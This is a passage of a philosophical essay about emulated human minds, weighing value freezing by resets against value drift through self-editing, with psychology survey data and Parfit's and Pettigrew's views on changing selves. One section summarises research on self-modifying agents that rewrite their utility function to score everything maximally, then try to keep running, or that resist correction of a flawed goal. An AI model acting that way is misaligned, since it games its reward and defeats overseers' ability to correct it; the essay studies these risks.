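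Some of what Judith cares about is also an adaptation to her time. Years of managing a hospital without enough beds may have taught her to treat refusing people as a mark of seriousness, and by 45 she may value that toughness for its own sake. In a century with plenty of beds, it would only hurt people. Williams's example of this sort of mistake is Prohibition. Congress wrote the ban itself into the Constitution when it could have proposed an amendment giving it the power to regulate alcohol. Later legislators who had lived under the ban and thought it a failure therefore needed a supermajority to end it. Williams scorns lawmakers who believed themselves wiser than successors who would know more. A frozen Judith is in a worse position in one respect, because the operator deletes the copies who see how her policies turn out.

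### Death or a lost evening

The hospital starts a copy of Judith at nine o'clock. At ten it deletes her and starts another copy from the same saved state. Did somebody die when the hospital deleted the first copy?

Shulman's answer draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whether or not they make someone the same person. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's lunch. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can link Judith at 45 to a five-year-old whose life she no longer remembers at all. Shulman suggests that, on a view like this, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy made the night before might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking.

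The comparison is better than it first looks, because the drinker also had an evening of thoughts and feelings that nobody will remember, and people don't usually say that someone died that night. But the new Judith does not descend from the one who worked from nine to ten. Both descend from the saved state, so they are something like sisters who have almost all of their past in common. Shulman acknowledges that views about whether people survive as their own later copies don't settle what to say about such siblings.

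Philosophers disagree even about the simpler case. In their 2020 survey, Bourget and Chalmers asked about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere from new matter. 35% said that the traveller survives and 40% that the traveller dies. Shulman had cited an earlier survey of a narrower group, in which survival was slightly ahead. On personal identity in general, 44% favoured a psychological view, 19% a biological one, and 15% the view that identity is a further fact beyond both. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* also lists a question about uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Neither scenario describes a reset, where the replacement lacks the last stretch of the original's experience, so the survey gives no direct estimate of how many philosophers would call a reset a death. But given how divided they are about teletransportation,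 it is hard to be confident that a reset isn't a death.

Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading a person is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, rather than a particular thing, like one printed copy. He thinks this conflicts with the leading theories of personal identity. If he is right and Judith is like a novel, deleting one copy doesn't end her existence, just as burning one paperback of *Emma* doesn't end the novel's. But if that copy has lived for ten years since the scan, deleting it destroys what those years added to her mind, which exists nowhere else.

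The length of the interval therefore matters, though theories disagree about how. Suppose the hospital runs one Judith continuously for a year. With hourly resets it deletes 8,760 copies, each of whom loses at most an hour. With a single reset at the end of the year it deletes one copy, who loses the whole year. The total experience erased is the same. If every deletion is a death, hourly resets are thousands of times worse. If the harm is the loss of psychological connections, the yearly reset is probably worse, because a copy can form a friendship or change her mind in a year but usually not in an hour. An operator who wants stable values will prefer short intervals anyway, which gives it a motive to believe the theory that implies they are harmless.

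Shulman also describes people who would accept deletion even if they thought it was death. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Her willingness depends on whether she can consent for all those copies, not on any theory of identity.

### Signing for someone who doesn't exist yet

Suppose Judith agrees to the resets on the morning of her scan. Every fresh copy remembers agreeing, and at nine o'clock she probably still agrees. An hour later her consent is still recent, about as old as a patient's when surgery is delayed. But a copy may change her mind, either because she has run for years or because something in her hour persuaded her. Ordinarily a person may withdraw consent, and the later refusal overrides the earlier agreement.

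One exception in psychiatry is the self-binding directive, in which a person with an episodic mental illness instructs clinicians to treat her during a future severe episode even if she refuses at the time. Lawmakers in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for these directives. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 50 articles on the subject and lists promoting the patient's autonomy among the reasons in favour.

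*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports what people with the illness think of these directives. In late 2017, the charity Bipolar UK sent an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. After exclusions, the researchers had answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 77% thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13% were neutral, and 10% were against it.

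The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Of these, 82% endorsed directives, and 89% of the endorsers explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. One wrote: "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among the 65 who rejected directives, 40% said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Many respondents were writing from experience, since 62% of the 565 had been in hospital for their mental health at least once.

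The response rate was only 5.6%, including carers, who filled in a separate questionnaire. Respondents were mostly well-educated white British women. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. So 77% is not a reliable estimate for everyone with bipolar disorder. But the study does show that a substantial number of people, many of them with experience of severe illness, want their earlier decisions to override their later ones, most of them for the same reason.

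That reason only partly applies to an emulation. Most endorsers wanted to bind themselves because they regarded the later self as impaired. If a fault in the simulation makes a copy of Judith paranoid, a directive that returns her to a saved state looks much like the psychiatric case. But if a colleague persuades the copy that animal pain matters, the endorsers' main reason doesn't apply, because nothing is wrong with her thinking. The directive would override her simply because she disagrees with Judith at 45.

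A person with bipolar disorder has often been through several episodes before she signs a directive, whereas Judith has never been an emulation and can't know what she is agreeing to. The patient can also revoke the directive after she recovers if she resents what the doctors did, but once the operator has reset a copy of Judith, she can't look back on the reset. The next copy will say she is content with the arrangement however badly the last hour went.

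Linssen and Koene mention a suffering emulated person who asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. Scheduled resets would erase the person's memory of making that request and of the hour that led to it. Judith could ask to die every afternoon for ten years, and each morning's copy wouldn't know unless somebody had kept a record and was willing to act on it.

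### Emma

Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma. A company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, tunes her until she thinks coherently, and trains her to serve human interests. The company erases her memory after undesirable choices, deceives her about whether she is in the real world, and rolls her back to earlier, more productive states. As an extra safeguard, it gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values.

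They count ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs her: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. A company has to avoid or justify every one of these wrongs before its conduct is acceptable, they argue, though they don't claim that anyone will treat emulations exactly like this or that ethical treatment is impossible. They think the burden remains even if we doubt whether emulations are conscious. On their view, a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to an ordinary human's would be enough to require a justification, given how many copies there are and how long they run.

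A company might reply that Emma's life is good on balance, or that it could make up for the harm with pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer that benefiting someone doesn't usually cancel a wrong against her, and that benefiting a later copy doesn't help one the company has already deleted. The company might also argue that treating Emma strictly protects humanity from something worse. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders in this way, though they don't rule the argument out in principle. It might justify strict treatment of a sufficiently dangerous emulation, but it doesn't justify a hospital freezing an administrator because she is good at her job.

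Judith's case is milder than Emma's. She was an adult with her own values before the scan, so her operators don't have to manufacture her character or the consent she gives that morning. They also don't have to lie to her about where she is. But the freeze still involves several of the ten wrongs, and Bradley and Saad's attempts to repair Emma's treatment apply to it quite directly.

The hospital could store each copy instead of deleting her. Bradley and Saad object that saving backups of Emma reduces wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation, and they ask what would stop anyone from eventually destroying the backups too. The objection is weaker if the hospital stops a copy and keeps her file, since that creates nobody new. But the hospital would still have thousands of stopped Judiths and no plan to run them again.

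Stunting is harder to avoid. Bradley and Saad use the term for artificially limiting someone's capacities for reasons that don't benefit her, and they include Emma's capacity to modify her own values. They argue that even if she were shaped to sincerely welcome her situation, she should still have the chance to reflect on her values and perhaps change them. If she does change them, treatment that was acceptable before may become wrong. They make a similar point about consent, since Emma's psychology changes so much that her agreement at one moment doesn't guarantee her agreement later. Judith's operators get a fresh agreement every hour by resetting her, which removes any copy who might have come to refuse.

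The cost depends on the kind of freeze. Running only fresh copies means deleting people and preventing those who remain from growing. Fixing the values inside a running mind avoids the deletions, but the operator has to interfere with the mind's thinking whenever it starts to change those values, which comes close to what Bradley and Saad call brainwashing. Freezing authority is the gentlest of the three. Judith can run for as long as she likes, make friends, read philosophy and come to care about pigs. But she can't act on her new values at work, because the hospital still follows the rulings of the stored Judith. That leaves her disenfranchised. Many human employees also carry out policies they disagree with, but they can resign, and whether the arrangement is tolerable for Judith depends a good deal on whether she can resign too.

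## How would errors build up if an emulation edited itself freely?

Suppose the hospital gives up on freezing Judith's values, lets one copy of her run for as long as she likes, and gives her the tools to edit her own mind. Her values can then change through both experience and her edits. Psychologists have measured how much people's values change in ordinary life, which gives a rough baseline for an emulation that never edits itself. Nobody has comparable evidence about editing, so claims about its effects rest on arithmetic, a thought experiment and a few theorems about idealised agents.

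### How much people's values change

Most of the studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, security, achievement, power and universalism (roughly, concern for everyone). People rate how important each value is to them, then do so again years later. Researchers usually measure stability by the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If they rank people by how important power is to each of them, and repeat the ranking ten years later, a correlation of 1 means that nobody has changed places, and 0 means that the first ranking doesn't help predict the second.

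Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, questioned 1,599 Dutch people about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive rounds, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first round and the last. Much of the shortfall from 1 is probably noise rather than real change, because someone in a bad mood answers differently. But noise should lower the correlation about as much over one year as over twelve, so the real change shows up mainly in the drop from 0.53 to 0.44, which is about a sixth.

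Other studies also find slow change. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) followed 270 people in their twenties over three rounds, each four years apart. Their values had an average correlation of 0.69 between the first two rounds and 0.77 between the last two. In *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) studied 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found their priorities highly stable. The one exception was how much women valued tradition, conformity and security, which was most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

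Young people's values change more than older people's. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 over three years, depending on the value. Among the Dutch, the youngest generation had the lowest correlation over twelve years (0.34) and the baby boomers had the highest (0.47). In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) found that values keep changing until about age 40, based on two German surveys that followed people for 18 and 26 years. On average, people came to care more about others and about tradition and security, and less about success and power.

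Research on personality is older and covers far more people. *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies and adjusted the results to an interval of 6.7 years between tests. The correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.64 at age 30, and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A newer meta-analysis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), draws on 189 samples with 178,503 people. It confirms the rise in early life but finds little further increase after 25. Personality and values are different, but *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that values about self-interest and the wider community were nearly as stable as personality traits over three years.

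At 45, Judith is past the age when most people's values change fastest, and an unedited copy of her would probably have much the same values after ten years of ordinary life. That is less certain for any one person than for the average. Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but it was 0.47 or lower for a quarter of people, and for at least one it was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. Noise may explain some of these cases, but the hospital still can't know in advance whether Judith's values would stay steady.

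### Do the correlations level off?

Twelve years is a short time for a mind that could live indefinitely. Whether the correlations keep falling or level off matters much more over centuries. Fraley and Roberts (2005) argue that psychologists can learn little from the size of a correlation about the processes that keep people stable or change them, and should look instead at the pattern across the life course.

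If people lose a constant share of their resemblance to their earlier selves each year, the correlation between their earlier and later personalities falls towards zero. *Personality over time* (2021) estimates from an early set of results that personality correlates at 0.96 from one year to the next, which implies about 0.65 over ten years. If that rate held, the correlation would be 0.13 after fifty years and below 0.02 after a hundred.

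The alternative is that something underneath stays fixed, such as a person's genes. The correlation would then fall for a while and settle at a level that depends on how strong this fixed influence is. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019) discusses a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack that put the stable part of personality at 80% in the oldest age group and suggested that the correlation settles very quickly. If so, people should resemble their earlier selves as closely after twenty years as after ten, but the longer data don't show this. The stable part, if there is one, is probably smaller than 80%.

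The Dutch values data don't show levelling off either. The average correlation was about 0.54 for rounds one year apart, 0.525 for rounds three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. It fell by about 1.5% a year at first and 1.9% a year afterwards. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and twelve years may be too short for a floor to appear. If the decline continued at 1.9% a year, the correlation corrected for noise would be about 0.15 after a century.

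There are few longer studies of values. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only two earlier publications that followed adults' values over a substantial part of their lives, the Dutch and German ones above. So we don't yet know whether something anchors human values permanently or only slows their change.

Whether something pulls a drifting value back makes little practical difference for a living person, because she dies before the two cases differ much. For an emulation, it could make a large difference. Suppose that each year some event pushes one of Judith's values by one unit in a random direction. If nothing pulls the value back, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time and reaches about 32 units after 1,000 years. If something pulls it a tenth of the way back every year, the typical distance never exceeds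 about 2.3 units, however long she runs.

Several things might keep a person's personality stable. Genes build a brain and body with a particular temperament, and twin studies suggest that they account for a good deal of this stability over the long run. Surroundings seem to contribute more as people get older. By middle age, most people have colleagues, a spouse and friends who expect them to stay the same.

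Judith's emulation would start with the brain her genes helped build, but free editing would let her change it. If she reduced how strongly she feels other people's distress, she would be altering what used to bring her back to kindness after a bad month. After that, she would return to the edited level instead. She could also leave the hospital and spend her time with whomever she liked. This is an inference from a simple model, and nobody knows which features of a brain keep its values stable, or whether one edit could destabilize them. But a person who has stayed the same for thirty years has done so with all these influences in place, so her record is weak evidence about what she would be like without them.

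### A thousand years in a year

An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 1,000 years in one calendar year, about two years and nine months in a day, and about six weeks in an hour. Even if such speeds arrive late, they show how far we would have to extrapolate from the human evidence. At that speed, Judith would live through the length of the Dutch study in about four and a half days. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and 50 years later. Judith would live through 50 years in 18 days, and through twenty times that in a year.

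An emulation's values might change less in each year of experience than a living person's would, however, so it would be a mistake simply to multiply human drift by 1,000. Leijen and colleagues list three sources of value change that Schwartz proposed for adults: upheavals in society such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and life events such as marriage or retirement. An emulation could escape physical decline, and a fast one would find the outside world almost motionless. A four-year war would last 4,000 years for her, and she would wait weeks for an answer to a question that took a human colleague an hour.

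Her values might also change more, because people in the slower outside world could no longer correct her. A living administrator who becomes a little harsher hears about it from her sister that weekend. Between one weekend and the next, the fast Judith lives for 19 years, and unless other emulations run at her speed, she spends them alone or with her own copies. No human has lived like that, so we have no good estimate of how far her values would move. Human studies seem to support some confidence about the first few decades of an emulation's experience, but almost none about the tenth century.

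### Would she see it coming?

Someone who edits herself has to predict what the edit will do to her. People may not be good at predicting even ordinary changes in themselves. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described the "end of history illusion", in which adults say they have changed a lot in the past ten years but expect to change much less in the next ten.

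Later work suggests that part of this may be accurate. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports a study in which people aged 18 to 40 compared their present traits with those they had ten years earlier or expected to have ten years later. They thought they had become more open and more extraverted but didn't expect either trait to change further. This is close to how people actually change, since openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The participants may simply have known what people are usually like at different ages.

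*Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* considers a less flattering explanation for British participants, which is that they may want to believe they have improved greatly and are now at their best, leaving little room for further improvement. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* notes that how people think their values are changing can differ substantially from how they are actually changing.

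None of these explanations would help Judith much. If people misjudge their future selves, she will probably misjudge hers. If they judge well because they know how people usually age, she can't do the same, because nobody knows what an emulation is usually like at 300 or after its fortieth edit. And if people tend to approve of whoever they currently are, she will approve of each edit after making it, whether or not it was a good one.

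### Gandhi and the pills

A thought experiment about Gandhi shows how someone with good values could edit them away without ever making a choice that looked terrible to him. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die, and he knows that they would if he took it.

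Gandhi is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. When he gets the same offer again, he might sensibly decide that he could take five of these pills and still be sure of keeping to his ideals.

But as *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* points out, the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of the original's pacifism, so he cares a little less about keeping it. He wouldn't want to become a murderer, but dropping to 90% seems fine to him. If every Gandhi accepts a successor 5% more murderous than himself, this one will take five more pills, and so will the next, until the last of them is killing people.

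No single Gandhi in the series wanted that result. Each judged his own few pills correctly by his own values, but each pill also changed the values he would use to judge the next. An investor can learn from a bad investment because the loss doesn't normally make her like bad investments more, whereas Gandhi's losses reduce his wish to avoid further losses. The original Gandhi might try to bind his successors to stop at 95%, but whether such limits would work for an emulation is a separate question.

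Judith could get into the same position even if nobody offered her money, by dulling the distress she feels when she refuses people treatment. If she reduces it by 1%, she still feels nearly all of it. But the next time she considers the same edit, her distress is a slightly weaker sign that something is wrong.

### Losing 1% at a time

Suppose each edit leaves Judith with 99% of whatever commitment to her patients she had before it. After n edits she has 0.99ⁿ of it left:

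| Edits | Commitment remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 250 | 8% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If she makes one edit per week of her own experience, she reaches 37% in a little under two years. At 1,000 times human speed, that takes about 17 hours of calendar time, and she falls below 1% in three and a half days. She could stop caring whether the patients live while her colleagues are away from Friday to Tuesday.

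This calculation assumes that every edit removes the same share of Judith's commitment however much she has changed, so it leaves out what happened to Gandhi. Suppose instead that she accepts any edit if the loss seems small enough to her, and that a given loss bothers her in proportion to how much commitment she still has. On a scale that starts at 100, she is at first willing to lose one point. At 50, losing a point bothers her half as much, so she is willing to lose two. Her losses therefore speed up as her commitment falls. If every edit takes as much as she will accept, half of her commitment is gone after 38 edits and all of it after a little over fifty.

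Nobody knows whether a typical edit would weaken her commitment by 1%, and the total change depends heavily on whether the errors point in the same direction. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower her commitment by 1%, the changes would mostly cancel. After 100 edits she would typically be about 10% away from where she started, and after 500 about 22%. That is still worrying, but far smaller than the near-total loss in the table.

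Bias is therefore the important cause of large losses, and there are reasons to expect some. Judith chooses edits that make her life easier or her work faster, and her conscience often makes both harder. She will also notice an edit that makes her miserable sooner than one that makes her callous, because callousness doesn't hurt. She would therefore reverse more errors that make her care too much than errors that make her care too little. An employer who rewarded the boldest edits would add to this bias, and that pressure grows with the stakes.

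The same arithmetic applies if each edit removes 1% of her remaining indifference to pigs. After 500 edits she would have hardly any left, and many people would call that moral learning. Small edits can therefore compound into a large change for better or worse.

### When the edit is to something else

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2009 essay *Growing Up is Hard* that people who try to improve their minds might change their values by accident.

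His argument starts from how the brain evolved, with each part adapting to the others as they were. Human memory, for example, evolved in brains that also had human levels of fear, boredom and attention, so there is no reason to expect it to keep working well if one of those suddenly doubled in strength. An engineer who enlarges one part therefore puts all the others into conditions they didn't evolve for. The brain as a whole may become unbalanced even if the enlarged part does exactly what the engineer wanted.

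One of Yudkowsky's examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that tends to make people unusually sociable and unafraid of strangers. He cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's suggestion that some of the symptoms come from a frontal cortex that is too large relative to the rest of the brain, so its signals, including some social emotions, have too much influence. One alternative explanation is that people with the syndrome become good at social life because they practise it more than anything else. But if Deacon is right, changing the relative size of one part of the brain was enough to change what people want from each other.

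Suppose Judith wants to master new insurance codes faster, so she increases the rate at which her connections change when she learns. Her memory improves, but she may also learn more from every unpleasant patient. Adolescents' values are less stable than adults', and if part of the reason is that their brains change more readily, she may have made her own values less stable too. She would have no reason to suspect this, because she wasn't trying to change her values.

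Even an edit aimed at one value could shift others. *The Structure of Value Change* reports four studies that followed people over time in different countries and situations. When one value became more important, compatible values tended to rise and conflicting ones tended to fall. In Schwartz's scheme, achievement and power conflict with universalism and benevolence. If an edited brain behaves the same way, Judith would probably care less about strangers after making herself more ambitious. But these studies observed ordinary change, and an edit might have different effects.

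There are good objections to Yudkowsky's argument. Brains are fairly robust. Many people remain recognisably themselves after taking drugs that alter their brain chemistry or losing some tissue to a stroke. Evolution also favoured brains that helped people raise children on scarce food, so it may have passed over some improvements simply because they used too much energy. These could be safe for an engineer to make now. Some changes also keep the brain's parts in proportion. For example, speeding up the whole brain by the same factor should preserve its internal balance, provided that sights and sounds also arrive faster.

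These points make a catastrophe from a single modest edit less likely, but they do less to protect values. A robust brain adapts to a changed part by finding a new working balance, which may leave the person wanting slightly different things. If an edit left Judith unable to speak, somebody would notice at once and could restore an earlier state. But a slight loss of sympathy would be as hard to detect after an edit as after a faulty scan, so she would go on to the next edit with the loss uncorrected.

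### Agents that protect their goals

According to an old argument, self-editing should make a mind's goals more stable. A mind that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it, because it is more likely to get what it wants if its future self is still trying. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would therefore tend to protect its goals. Original Gandhi does this when he turns down the first pill.

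Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. They describe an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores everything that happens on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent chooses what to do by adding up the scores it expects in future, with later ones counting for less:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the scores at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At every step the agent can act on the world and can also replace its utility function or its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this power by letting the agent make any modification at any time. How the agent uses this power depends on how it judges its own future.

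A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to give itself a function that scores everything as 1. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function, chooses one that always gives the maximum score, and no longer has any reason to play well. In the worst case, its only remaining goal is to survive so that it keeps getting that score.

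An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function but forgets that a modified self will be making the decisions. It sees no difference between editing itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.

The third type, the *realistic* agent, also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts what its modified self would do. Only this type has reason to preserve its goals. The chess agent would see that a version of itself with full marks forever would play worse chess, which is a loss by its present standards. By the theorem, if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of itself will also act optimally by the original utility function.

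The proof works one step at a time. Suppose a successor would act worse, by the original standard, in some situation that might come up. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so it expects a lower total score from that successor than from staying as it is, and doesn't choose it. The successor it does choose acts as well as the original would have, and the same reasoning applies to each later choice. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already given a similar proof for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that the result holds however the agent breaks ties.

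If a human emulation were like the realistic agent, errors would never start to compound. Judith would foresee that the fiftieth edit would leave her a callous administrator, and she would count that against the first edit. But the theorem depends on several assumptions, and she meets few of them.

She doesn't have a utility function she can read, so she can't check a proposed edit against a written list of her values. She also discounts the future differently from the agent. Under the formula above, the agent's preferences between two future dates stay the same as the dates approach, whereas people often give extra weight to whatever comes next. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes someone who plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight, decides at midnight to play for ten more minutes, and repeats that decision every ten minutes until sunrise. His later choices override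 his plan even though his mind hasn't been edited. An emulation that discounts the future as people do could keep postponing its last edit in the same way.

Judith also can't predict what her edits will do. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it, and Everitt and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption is an important next step. If Yudkowsky is right about how the brain's parts depend on each other, this is where an emulation is weakest. Judith knows that an edit could change her values, so she isn't ignorant in the theorem's sense. But when she can't see an edit's side effect on her values, she will treat the edit as harmless, and the result is much the same as if she were.

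People are also partly hedonistic. Judith reduces her distress partly because she expects to feel better afterwards, and she will judge how she feels with the mind that the edit has produced. Many people would take something to calm their nerves, even though very few would give up everything they care about for permanent bliss.

The theorem also assumes that modifying itself can affect what an agent observes only by changing the actions it takes, so the agent can't be rewarded for the modification itself. Gandhi's million dollars violate this assumption, as would a hospital that gave more computing time to administrators who had edited out their hesitation. When an edit itself brings a reward, even an agent that foresees everything could decide that the reward is worth a weaker commitment. It would at least make that decision by its original values and consider the whole series of pills,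 whereas Gandhi goes wrong by considering only a few at a time.

The theorem also covers only agents that choose perfectly, and it gives no bound on how far a nearly perfect one might drift. Suppose Judith is very careful, and each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing serious, unnoticed damage to her values. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such edit in 500 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

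So the formal result doesn't offer much protection to an unmodified human emulation. She could use her first few edits to become more like the agent it describes, who knows its own values, foresees the effects of its edits, and judges them by the values it has before making them. But she would have to make those first edits without the abilities that make editing safe.

Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents. If somebody made a mistake in the original utility function, the agent will resist attempts to correct it. If the utility function was meant to change as the agent learned more, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. If Judith became this kind of agent at 45, no series of small edits would erode her loyalty to her patients, but she would also have a reason to remove whatever might one day have made her receptive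 to an argument about pigs.

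## By what standard can the two costs be compared?

Freezing Judith's values keeps her from ever caring about pigs, while letting them change may stop her from caring about her patients. Deciding which loss is greater requires measuring both on one scale, and the answer depends largely on the scale chosen.

There are four obvious standards. We could judge every later Judith by what she values at 45, or let each later Judith judge herself by her own values. We could ask what Judith at 45 would endorse if she knew the relevant facts and had all the time she needed to think. Or we could appeal to a moral truth that doesn't depend on what any Judith believes. The table applies each standard to three outcomes, still assuming that her indifference to pigs is a serious mistake.

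| Standard | Judith stays frozen | She comes to care about pigs | She hardens towards patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her values at 45 | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| The later self's own values | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| What she would endorse at 45 after reflection | Perhaps a loss | Perhaps a gain | Very probably a loss |
| Moral truth | The error continues | Gain | Loss |

Two people who use different rows will disagree about freezing even if they agree on every fact about Judith.

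### The Russian and his wife

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as only a "corrupted later self".

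In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

It is easier to justify refusing a friend who made you promise never to give him cigarettes, because addiction clouds his judgment when he asks for one. But Parfit asks us to suppose that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgment, and most people believe that anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him. Similarly, if a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can refuse her husband only if she thinks that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made the promise.

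A hospital that resets Judith after her change of heart about pigs is in the wife's position.

In an earlier version of the story (Parfit 1973), the husband asks his wife to regard the older man only as "his later self". The later version adds the word "corrupted", which favors the young man. Suppose a young landowner believes peasants exist to work his fields, and fears that age will make him generous. He signs a document that forbids him to give away any land, and he gets the same promise from his wife. The argument about promises is the same, but few readers would want her to keep this one. We probably sympathize with Parfit's Russian more because of his ideals than because he held them first.

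The idea of successive selves is also a problem for anyone who wants to freeze a mind. If the older man is a different person, the younger one was giving away that person's inheritance. Parfit raises a similar doubt about someone who promises help from "I, and all of my later selves", since he can arguably bind only his present self. Judith faces the same problem when she signs for her copies on the morning of the scan.

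The case for using an earlier self's wishes as the standard weakens the longer an emulation runs. Parfit imagines people with everlasting bodies whose direct psychological connections reach across only about five hundred years. When one of them says that he once explored the Himalayas, his hearers can't assume that he remembers it, or that his character then was anything like his character now. After a thousand years, Judith might be just as weakly connected to herself at 45. It is hard to see why the wishes she had at 45 should then settle what she may care about.

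However, judging by the present self's values doesn't always favour a freeze. Parfit holds that the value to him of his relation to a later self depends partly on how closely connected they are and partly on whether he thinks well of the later self's features. He would accept hypnosis that removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, and even all his memories of a wretched life, although he would be much less connected to the man who woke up. Judith at 45 might likewise welcome losing her temper less often. But she can't welcome a change that corrects a mistake she doesn't know she is making.

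### The self who lives with the result

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives an example that makes the later self's claim look stronger. Pettigrew has close friends, helps to run an evening club for disabled adults, and at present prefers that life to being a parent. But he knows that if he adopted a child he would come to love it, and that his later self, who would be the one living with the child, would prefer being a parent.

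He contrasts this with ordinary temptation. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media. Once logged on, he will want to stay for half an hour, and after logging off he will wish he had stayed for only five minutes. An app that cuts him off therefore pleases the self who installs it and the self who looks back, and frustrates only the one in between. Most of us are happy to let the earlier self win in such cases, but we are less willing when the change lasts, because there may be no later self who regrets it.

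Resetting Judith after one bad hour looks like installing the app, since she would probably have recovered by the next morning and been glad she did. If she had spent ten years thinking about animals, a reset would look more like forbidding the adoption.

Puberty brings a lasting change of this kind. A commenter on Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010), an essay against accepting value drift, asked whether readers were significantly worse off for having come to value sex. Hardly anyone would say yes, though a nine-year-old might be appalled at the prospect.

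Later selves tend to approve of themselves, as the hardened Judith and the last of the Gandhis do. If the later self's approval were the only standard, no lasting change could count as corruption, and an operator could justify an edit by making it thorough enough that the edited mind approved of it.

Asking which values a person would prefer to have doesn't help much either. Pettigrew points out that these higher-order preferences tend to change along with the others. Before adopting, he prefers to be someone who values his friends and the club most, and afterwards he would prefer to be someone who values his child most. He also rejects resolute choice, a rule under which a person picks the plan that looks best at the start and then sticks to it. Once someone had a plan for her whole life, the rule would forbid her ever to act on a new preference. Pettigrew can't see why "the dead hand of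 the past" should have so much control over her, and freezing an emulated mind's values gives the past the same control.

### A share for every self

Pettigrew proposes a compromise in his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), and summarises it in a 2021 piece of the same title for Open for Debate. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. Each self scores the possible outcomes by its own values, and the present self acts on a weighted average of the scores.

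For example, the hospital could buy its meat from farms that don't use crates, at some cost to other budgets. Suppose Judith at 45 scores this at −10, and the Judith who has come to care about pigs would score it at +30. If the younger self's weight is w and the older self has the rest, the average is

−10w + 30(1 − w) = 30 − 40w

The purchase goes ahead if w is below 0.75. (This assumes that the two Judiths' scores are on the same scale, a problem to which Pettigrew gives a good deal of attention.)

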